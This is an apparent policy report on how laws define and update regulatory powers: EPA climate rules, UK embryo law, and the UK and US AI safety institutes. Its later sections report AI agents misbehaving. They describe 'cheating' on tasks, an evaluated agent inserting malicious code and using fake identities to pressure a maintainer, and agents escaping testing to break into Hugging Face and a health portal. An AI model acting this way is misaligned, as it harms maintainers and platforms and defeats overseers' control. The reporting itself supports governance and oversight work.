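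The EPA has since used both decisions to give up its authority over greenhouse gases. On February 12, 2026, it repealed the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its main argument was that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise vehicle standards "for the purpose of addressing global climate change concerns", according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Seventeen health and environmental groups sued six days later, and a coalition of 24 states, along with cities and counties, sued in March. In April, 16 groups also asked the EPA to reconsider, and in June another suit challenged the procedure the agency had followed (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

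The main cases have moved slowly. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation, complained that in mid-August the federal appeals court in Washington had still not set a timetable for written arguments on the central question. On October 5 the court refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people pursued their challenge, according to *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026). The EPA has also repealed limits on power plants, and a New York-led coalition challenged that repeal on October 1, according to *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules* (Setty, 2026).

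Broad wording therefore let the United States regulate greenhouse gases without a new law, but it did not make the policy very stable. The EPA said it had this authority over cars in 1998, denied it in 2003, claimed it again in 2009 and denied it again in 2026, while the definition of "air pollutant" stayed the same. The present litigation could end these reversals. Since *Loper Bright*, courts treat a statute as having one best reading, and if the Supreme Court decides that this reading excludes climate change, a later administration could not restore the standards without Congress.

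### Cloned embryos

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 used a narrower definition. An embryo meant "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete" or an egg in the process of fertilisation. The act forbade anyone to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's cell, so no fertilisation took place. Doing the same with human cells would produce a live embryo that did not fit the words of the act. The campaign group ProLife Alliance took this point to court through its director, Bruno Quintavalle. The High Court agreed with him on November 15, 2001, which meant that for the moment nobody needed a licence to clone a human embryo or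 to place one in a woman's womb. The government rushed a bill through Parliament, and 19 days after the ruling it was a crime to implant an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002. In March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously confirmed in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* that cloned embryos were covered. Lord Bingham reasoned from the act's purpose, which he took to be regulating the creation and use of live human embryos outside the body. Parliament had mentioned fertilisation because it was then the only known way to make an embryo, and the phrase "where fertilisation is complete" specified when an embryo begins to count as one. Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made another way, because it did not know they were possible.

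This method, purposive interpretation, has limits. Lord Bingham gave the example of an act about dogs, which a court could apply to animals that people did not regard as dogs when Parliament passed it but do now, though never to cats. He relied on a test from an earlier case, under which a court decides whether the new thing belongs to the same class of facts as those Parliament was addressing. A court is more likely to find that it does if the act's purpose is clear and would otherwise fail, but it may not invent an answer to a question that Parliament never considered. The Lords thought a cloned embryo easily passed the test because it is alive, human and able to develop in the same way as any other embryo.

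Parliament wrote the result into law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008. The new definition is "a live human embryo", and it includes an egg undergoing fertilisation "or any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". The Act also lets ministers make regulations that expand the meaning of "embryo", "eggs" or "sperm" if developments in science or medicine make it necessary or desirable, though they may not add anything that contains non-human DNA. Both Houses must approve the regulations. Ministers can use this power to change the definition itself, which the FDA could not do with its deeming power.

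Another gap has opened because scientists can now get stem cells to arrange themselves into structures that resemble early embryos, without using an egg or sperm. These stem cell-based embryo models may help to explain miscarriage and early development. The law covers a model only if it is "a live human embryo", and the 2008 definition doesn't explain what makes something an embryo. Removing the reference to fertilisation made the definition wider but also circular. Peter Thompson, chief executive of the HFEA, has said that the act doesn't explicitly regulate the models, and has asked how closely one would have to resemble an embryo before it needed regulating.

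So far researchers have relied on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2024 by a group that Cambridge Reproduction and the charity Progress Educational Trust convened. Ministers could use the 2008 power to bring some models under the act, but they have not done so. One reason may be that the power works by treating a model as an embryo, which would subject it to the whole system of licences and prohibitions. That is too much for a crude model that could never develop further. The tobacco case was similar, since calling a cigarette a device would have led to a ban that nobody intended. An update power is easier to use if it also lets ministers choose which duties apply.

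### The 14-day limit

The best-known rule in the 1990 act is very narrow. It bans keeping a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days or after the primitive streak appears (a faint line that marks where the body will form), whichever comes first. A government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984. The committee could have used a vaguer test, such as the point at which an embryo can feel pain, but a count of days left much less to argue about. At least 12 countries have since put the same limit into law.

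People often credit the 14-day rule with giving the public enough confidence to tolerate embryo research at all. Anyone can check whether a firm limit has been kept, as with an inflation target. But for decades the rule barely constrained researchers. HFEA's internal discussion paper *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022) says the rule enjoyed considerable support but was "in one sense theoretical", because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped to respect the limit, and the rule has been properly tested only since then.

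The HFEA has now recommended extending the limit on human embryo research from 14 to 28 days. According to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, Thompson announced the proposal at a 2024 conference marking 40 years since Warnock's report. Research in the extra two weeks could help explain miscarriage and genetic conditions. Critics fear that extending the limit once science reaches it will show that it was never a moral limit, and that the 28-day limit will later be extended too. The HFEA can't change the limit itself, which is probably part of why the public trusts it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British research body, is reviewing the question and has published a neutral background paper, *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025).

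A numerical limit can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure when the technique changes. An embryo model may start at a stage that a normal embryo reaches only after several days, so the time since its creation is a poor guide to how developed it is. The 250-ton permit line had a similar problem, and a drafter who defines powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them should expect one too.

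The HFEA wants a longer limit, and in 2023 it also asked the government to modernise the 1990 act, which Parliament has substantially updated only once. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks science may be outpacing the law in areas including embryo models. Clinics may use only eggs from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes, so the present wording bans treatment with eggs and sperm grown from other cells, without anyone having decided whether it should.

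A more immediate problem for patients is that clinics sell many of them extra treatments with little evidence behind them. The HFEA can rate these "add-ons" but cannot stop clinics from offering them. In a June 2026 debate, speakers complained that the act contains no explicit principle of patient protection that would let the regulator intervene, according to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*. The act's drafters had concentrated on the moral status of the embryo and had not foreseen a large commercial market in which most patients pay for their own treatment.

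### How the routes compare

The table sets out how long each route took. The starting points differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Route | Example | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency stretches broad words | FDA and cigarettes | 3 years 7 months from rule to final judgment | The agency lost |
| Agency applies broad words after a court order | EPA and greenhouse gases | 10 years from petition to finding | The EPA repealed the finding after 16 years |
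| Court reads for purpose | Cloned embryos | 16 months from first ruling to last | Parliament confirmed it in 2008 |
| Express power to extend | E-cigarettes | Nearly 7 years from power to rule | Still in force, but it could not reach synthetic nicotine |
| New statute | Tobacco Control Act | 9 years from the FDA's defeat | Still in force |
| New statute | Synthetic nicotine | 13 months from Puff Bar's switch | A new molecule escaped it |
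| New statute | Ban on implanting cloned embryos | 19 days from the High Court ruling | The 2008 act replaced it |

The express power was slower than two of the three new statutes, even though the usual argument for such powers is that agencies can move faster than legislatures. The FDA had to fight a lawsuit, draft a proposal, answer many comments and decide whether to include expensive cigars, and Congress had set no deadline for using the power. A drafter can require the agency to decide within a fixed time after it receives evidence of a new risk, or let it act at once and seek approval afterwards, as the Treasury may with urgent orders for the Financial Policy Committee.

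Legislatures moved quickly when the fix was small and few people openly opposed it. In 2001, almost nobody in Parliament wanted to defend human cloning, and the sentence about synthetic nicotine fitted into a spending bill that had to pass. Setting up a whole system of tobacco regulation was much harder. It would be unwise to count on a legislature to act quickly against a risk that a powerful industry denies.

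British and American courts also read the same kind of wording differently. The Lords looked to Parliament's purpose and extended a narrow definition to cloned embryos, which its drafters had not imagined. American judges now ask whether Congress clearly authorised what the agency wants to do, at least when the stakes are high. The comparison isn't perfect, because nobody expected the licensing of cloned embryos to transform an industry. Still, a drafter in Washington needs to be more explicit about powers than one in London, who can rely more on a clear statement of purpose.

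### What American drafters need to write down

Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* mentions rules for developing AI among the matters that judges, not agencies, would now settle. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), by Charlie Bullock, Suzanne Van Arsdale and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, lists the end of *Chevron* deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine among the obstacles to updating a regulatory definition quickly. Quick updates matter for AI because a definition of the most advanced models may be out of date within a year or two.

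The doctrine is also hard to predict. In *The New Major Questions Doctrine* (2023), Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman argue that the Supreme Court treats political controversy and novelty as signs that a question is major. An industry can create controversy by campaigning against a rule, and any rule for a new risk will be novel. By these standards, a federal order to stop the release of a leading AI model would almost certainly count as major, because it would affect companies worth trillions of dollars and a technology Congress has argued about for years.

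Federal agencies therefore take a considerable risk by regulating AI under old laws. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of very large models to report their safety tests. Critics argued that this stretched a law about industrial supplies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question.

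In a 2023 case on student loans, Justice Amy Coney Barrett offered a useful guide to how explicit a statute must be. She imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." If the babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days, she has gone too far, although the trip fits the literal instruction. The answer would be different if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter, or if the babysitter had taken the children there before. On this view, courts look for evidence that the legislature had this kind of action in mind, but don't require it to list every detail.

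For an AI law, this suggests defining powers precisely and leaving risks more open. Suppose a statute lets a body "take other action necessary for the safety of AI systems". This catch-all would probably support a new research programme, because studying a risk imposes nothing on anyone, but it would be a poor basis for halting a product launch. A stronger clause would say that the body may delay the release of a covered model for up to 60 days, including for a severe risk that the statute doesn't list. Congress would then have made the important decision, that an agency may stop a release, and left the agency to identify the danger.

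The same approach works for definitions. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can authorise an agency to define "covered model" and revise the definition, and courts should respect revisions that stay within the limits Congress set. The FDA's experience shows that this authority should cover the core definition, not just the list of products under it. The EPA's experience shows that the statute should let the agency change any number it contains. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission amend some of its thresholds and lists.

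An American statute cannot leave everything open, though, because the Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates authority. The Supreme Court applied that test generously in June 2025, when it upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, but three justices dissented. A list of factors for the agency to weigh, such as a model's capabilities, the number of its users and how hard it would be to withdraw, would help to satisfy the test and give judges something to check.

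None of this constrains a body that only tests models with their developers' consent and publishes what it finds. The major questions doctrine limits what an agency can impose on others, so Congress can safely describe an institute's research functions very broadly. Bills that would create a regulator, such as the FRONTIER Act, need the more careful wording.

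## The UK AI Security Institute, a body without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute still has no statute, and ministers have changed its remit more than once since 2023. The institute has benefited a good deal from this informality, but it cannot require developers to give it access to their models.

### From taskforce to security institute

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce was to research the safety of advanced AI, find new uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. In November 2023 ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which took over only the safety work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the other two jobs. Ministers thus separated safety from promotion with a single policy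 paper, although one minister remained responsible for both. The US Congress took 20 years to separate them for nuclear power.

The 2023 paper let the institute adjust its activities within its mission of minimising surprise. The institute would start by testing models, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The paper defined AI safety to include physical, psychological, social and economic harms, whether accidental or deliberate. It covered the most capable general-purpose models and specialised systems with a high potential for harm. Almost any risk from advanced AI fell within these definitions. The institute planned to include biased outputs and discrimination among its first subjects for testing.

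On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes. Kyle had also launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from anywhere.

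Kyle and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, played down the change. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. They had an interest in stressing continuity, but later evidence mostly supports them. In May 2026 the institute was still studying how AI can manipulate people, which the 2023 paper had listed under effects on society. Narayan (2026) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, that the institute was also researching loss of control. The clearest loss was the work on bias. The 2023 paper had not listed freedom of speech as a subject for testing, so excluding it probably removed very little.

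Citing an international report on AI safety, Kyle also wrote in the letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. This left open the subject of risks from the models themselves, which became important in 2026.

Two outside groups objected to the new remit for opposite reasons. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the industry, welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would investigate the dangers of using frontier AI in defence, but warned against superficial checks that would clear such systems before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluation to be insulated from industry partnerships. The government had given some grounds for this concern, because its press release about the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, negotiated by a separate government unit, to help the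 economy grow. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic but, to avoid a conflict of interest, sold his stake after joining the institute.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, thought the government had changed too little. Its paper *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread best practice in using AI. Bhatti argued there that dropping bias from the institute's work mattered little because it had always concentrated on extreme risks, which seems a fair description of its priorities. But the proposal would have had the same body promote AI and test it for danger, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

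### What informality made possible

The institute's best-known work is its test of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. In the same period, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled hacker would usually need.

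Ministers almost immediately cited the Mythos result in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (April 15, 2026), which warned that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise.

The Mythos test is weak evidence that a wide remit helps with unforeseen risks, because cyberattacks had been on the institute's list since 2023 and stayed there after the renaming. It is better evidence that expertise and good relations with developers are valuable, because the institute already employed people who knew how to test the model and Anthropic had no legal duty to hand it over.

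The institute needed no new mandate to study autonomous misbehaviour, because Kyle had left loss of control within its remit. Some of its research concerns what it calls cheating, when a model does something outside its task or breaks the task's rules. According to Mondaq (2026), the findings suggest that cheating may become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. The institute has also published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model.

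Some of the misbehaviour happened in the institute's own tests. In July 2026 an agent the institute was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The institute discovered and disclosed the incident itself. But Wählisch (2026), who studies AI governance at the University of Birmingham, points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. He recommends an independent process for reviewing serious incidents. Because the British institute has no statute, it will have such a process only if it or a minister chooses to set one up.

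The institute also gained money and staff quickly. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million of government funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. Staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000, and many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

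The main advantage of having no statute was speed, since ministers could have funded a statutory body just as generously. The lack of a statute also makes the institute's funding less secure. In its 2023 paper, the government promised to maintain annual funding for the rest of the decade, but only if the institute could show that it still needed that much.

### How the institute lost access to American models

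The institute has always relied on promises for its access to models. In 2023 the leading companies pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, and the government said only that it would seek the same for the institute. Even companies that cooperate do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their models.

In 2026 the institute also began to depend on the consent of the American government. On June 12 the Trump administration issued an export control directive that in effect barred foreign users from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the directive less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The directive seems to have come too late to interfere with British testing. A minister told the House of Lords on June 16 that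 the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The next restriction did affect the institute. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without submitting it for a British test. This was the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and was in daily conversation with developers.

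On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's reported request to withhold new models from the institute covered these releases. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to the Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That statement is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American agencies had finished with Astra by then. Either way, the American government was deciding when the institute could start testing.

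On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, by then minister for AI, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but, the Indian Express noted, did not specify all of them. The reported request in September had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement confirms that testing had resumed, but not that the institute had regained everything it had lost. Narayan credited conversations with the American government, but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

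A British statute would probably not have prevented the September episode. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company under pressure from Washington might delay its British launch. A statute would be more useful when the only obstacle to testing is the company's reluctance.

A statute could also help Parliament supervise the institute. In a letter of September 7, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee's July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away. This is only one minor delay, but it shows how much this supervision depends on goodwill. The Bank of England, by contrast, is legally required to publish its decisions and meeting minutes.

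### The dispute over legislation

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that existing expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, and should do so at the point of use. In October a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute, and Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer for the government.

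This approach suits an AI system that reads scans or approves loans, because a medical or financial regulator already supervises the organisation using it, but it doesn't suit a model that escapes during testing, before it has any customers. OpenAI agents did this in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

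Members of the House of Lords already had a bill they could try to amend, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would strengthen the cyber security duties of organisations that run essential services and of their suppliers. In February 2026 a minister had opposed adding AI risks to its reporting rules, saying this would give "undue priority" to one source of risk. The minister described the bill as "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. But by late August peers had proposed several amendments on AI.

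Lord Clement-Jones proposed the most ambitious amendment for the institute, which appears in the list of amendments to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would let the institute set safety standards for certain frontier AI systems, inspect them, and require remedies that could include suspension. Ministers would define "frontier AI system" by regulations, using computing power, capabilities or any other matter they considered appropriate, so the definition would be easy to update. But the institute could use these powers only if a system posed a material risk to the computer networks behind essential activities. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it also threatened those networks.

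The amendment also would not give the institute a full statutory footing. It sets no objective for the institute and does not guarantee that the institute will continue to exist, and the minister could designate a replacement body to hold the powers. A later government could still rename, move or redirect the institute, much as Kyle did.

Other peers suggested smaller roles. Lord Tarassenko wanted digital service providers that rely on AI to follow the institute's guidance when managing security risks. Baroness Kidron proposed letting the institute bring a small provider within the bill if it posed a disproportionately large risk. Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator that could recommend extending the law to new activities, much as the Financial Policy Committee can for finance. The government was rejecting a single regulator when Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* described the debate.

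Ministers also rejected an amendment that would have let them order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. The Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. That is true of misuse abroad, but the amendment was meant for emergencies in which an AI system was already putting British infrastructure or lives at risk.

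The government shifted its position on October 12, when it announced a plan to add loss-of-control risks to the bill. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this would include reporting serious incidents and near misses and properly reviewing serious AI incidents. The announcement carried by WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) was worded more cautiously, referring to "examining stronger legal protections". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, complained that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Polo's criticism, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, also covered incident reporting, which was still under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services.

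A reporting duty limited to those operators would miss incidents the victims had not noticed. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, said an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health portal had taken months to detect and disclose. A developer can check its own agents' activity, so it may find such an incident first.

The bill's slow progress supports the case for informality, since Kyle redirected the institute with a speech. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that the government introduced the bill on November 12, 2025, and the Commons passed it on June 16, 2026. It had reached report stage in the House of Lords by late September, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, and was still in the Lords when Narayan spoke in October. In those 11 months, the government had abolished the department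 that introduced it.

Supporters of the present arrangement can also argue that companies might be less open with a regulator. When the institute's testers break through a model's safeguards, they tell the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. But the need for goodwill may make the institute less frank. Wählisch warns that an institute could lose a developer's future cooperation by criticising it too forcefully, and that the developer can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found.

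These arguments are mostly about regulatory powers. They are much weaker against a short statute that fixed the institute's purpose, protected its freedom to publish and required it to report to Parliament, while leaving access to models voluntary. Neither the ministers' replies nor Clement-Jones's amendment addresses that option. Such a statute would not have given British testers access to Mythos 5.1, but it would have required Kyle to ask Parliament before changing the institute's purpose.

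### Germany's choice

Germany has not yet made most of these decisions. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create an AI Security Institute to analyse advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. The idea had gained wider attention during a debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants to limit the institute to research on systemic threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty, with no regulatory role. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it also to look at ethics, privacy and human oversight, and at how employers, health services, public authorities and the police use AI. Bitkom's plan resembles the British institute's remit since 2025, while the researchers' plan is closer to its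 broad remit of 2023.

A research institute without powers would be less of a problem in Germany than in Britain, because the EU's AI Office can already enforce rules on general-purpose models. But the AI Office's powers help only if the institute's findings reach someone who has to act on them. Wählisch wants Germany to settle which authority can demand corrective action and when the institute must involve the AI Office or the federal cyber security agency. Bitkom's narrow mandate could work well if the law required the institute to refer serious findings to a named regulator.

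## The US AI centre and the bill that would define it

The American counterpart of Britain's institute also has no statute, and it has had three names in three years. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which a House committee approved in June 2026, would write its purpose and duties into law. The bill would let the centre study almost any risk from AI but would not give it any power over companies.

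### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not make the testing public or include every leading developer.

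The institute nearly lost much of its staff after the change of president. Most were still on probation in early 2025, which exposed them to the job cuts Elon Musk was leading across the government. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes the institute's escape from the cuts to pushback from Congress, support in the tech industry and the staff's technical skills.

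In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre's new tasks included looking for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in foreign AI and, according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Lutnick did not need Congress's approval to tell a testing body to defend American companies abroad.

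The centre kept much of its work when its name changed. It continued to evaluate models and published a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored H.R. 9363, said at a hearing in January 2026 that the two versions of the centre had many of the same functions. MeriTalk reported that he wanted a statute because he thought it unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency".

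### The June 2026 executive order

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models, and the centre renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House was preparing a separate system. President Trump postponed an executive order on May 21, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews of new models but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

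The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order signed on June 2, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorise licensing or compulsory approval.

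The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The NSA can therefore change the threshold without a new order, but only for cyber risks. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

The order does not mention the centre. The three lead agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. Officials also told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

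The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final but did not disclose it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check for the gaps that the Congressional Research Service had warned about in July: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money.

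In late September Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

By November the centre had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre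 more influence and money.

### The centre's duties under H.R. 9363

The House Science Committee replaced the original bill with a new text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The word "safety" does not appear in the substitute. In 2024 the same committee had approved a similar bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, to ensure American leadership in research, development and evaluation of the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) still includes American leadership but omits those three qualities.

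The centre's first activity would be to measure risks related to AI systems, "including national security risks and economic security risks". This is the widest clause in the bill because the word "including" leaves the list open, so the centre could study a danger that nobody in Congress has thought of.

The centre would also help companies and federal agencies share information about such risks, and support activities that keep the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation. The second task widens the mandate towards promotion and mainly protects the industry's competitive position. The bill doesn't rank the centre's activities, so it would create a mild form of the dual mandate that caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission.

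The director's duties are more specific. One is to evaluate and improve the security of covered AI systems and reduce the risk of misuse, including seven listed threats. Among them are jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), data leaks, tampering, and extraction (an attacker copying a model). All seven concern weaknesses that people can exploit to attack models, their owners or their users, and none covers a model that causes harm on its own initiative. The list is open, so it doesn't forbid other work, but it narrows the mandate in practice because staff and budget officials can see from it what Congress cares about most.

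The director must also set up a process for voluntary evaluations of risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The clause covers a wide range of risks but gives the director limited power, since a developer can refuse. That protects companies' control over their unreleased models. The director may also evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system", which would allow tests of already public models without an agreement with the developer.

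The last duty is a catch-all covering any other action the director considers necessary for the centre's activities. It widens the centre's functions and protects it from disputes over whether a new project fits the list. But it covers promotion as fully as testing, because it applies to all of the centre's activities, including support for American leadership.

The most adaptable part of the bill is its definition of the AI systems it covers. Within 180 days of enactment, the centre would have to publish a definition of "covered artificial intelligence system" based on the characteristics and capabilities of systems that matter for national or economic security. The director could then update it whenever appropriate. This widens the mandate and protects it from going out of date. The tobacco law does not let its core definition be revised this way, and the bill has no fixed threshold like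 the Clean Air Act's. Because the definition would impose no duties on companies, the director could probably change it without years of rulemaking.

The bill has two weaknesses. It sets a deadline for the first definition but none for updates, and the director would have to coordinate with the White House science office, the intelligence director and the cybersecurity agency, any of which could slow an update.

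An annual report to Congress would cover new or emerging capabilities that AI systems have or could plausibly gain in the coming years, if those capabilities may affect national or economic security. This widens the mandate by making the centre look ahead, and it protects Congress from surprises. However, the commerce secretary would submit the report and could tone down unwelcome warnings. The bill also doesn't require anyone to respond to the report.

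### What the centre could not do

The bill gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. This protects companies from new obligations and keeps the centre outside the major questions doctrine.

The centre also may not publish information that a company provides unless the company consents, and no federal, state, local or tribal government may use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The bill does not make clear whether this covers the centre's own test results. The restriction is meant to let developers report flaws without fear that a report will lead to a new rule against them. But it makes the centre's work less useful to every other public body. If a company told the centre that its medical chatbot gave dangerous advice, a health regulator would have to find evidence elsewhere before acting. Wählisch advised Germany to take nearly the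 opposite approach to information from companies.

The sunset clause would end the centre's legal basis five years after enactment. This protects Congress's control, because legislators would have to reconsider the centre, but it could also leave the centre without a statute if Congress were too divided to renew it. If the bill became law in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, even though it authorises funding until the end of September 2032.

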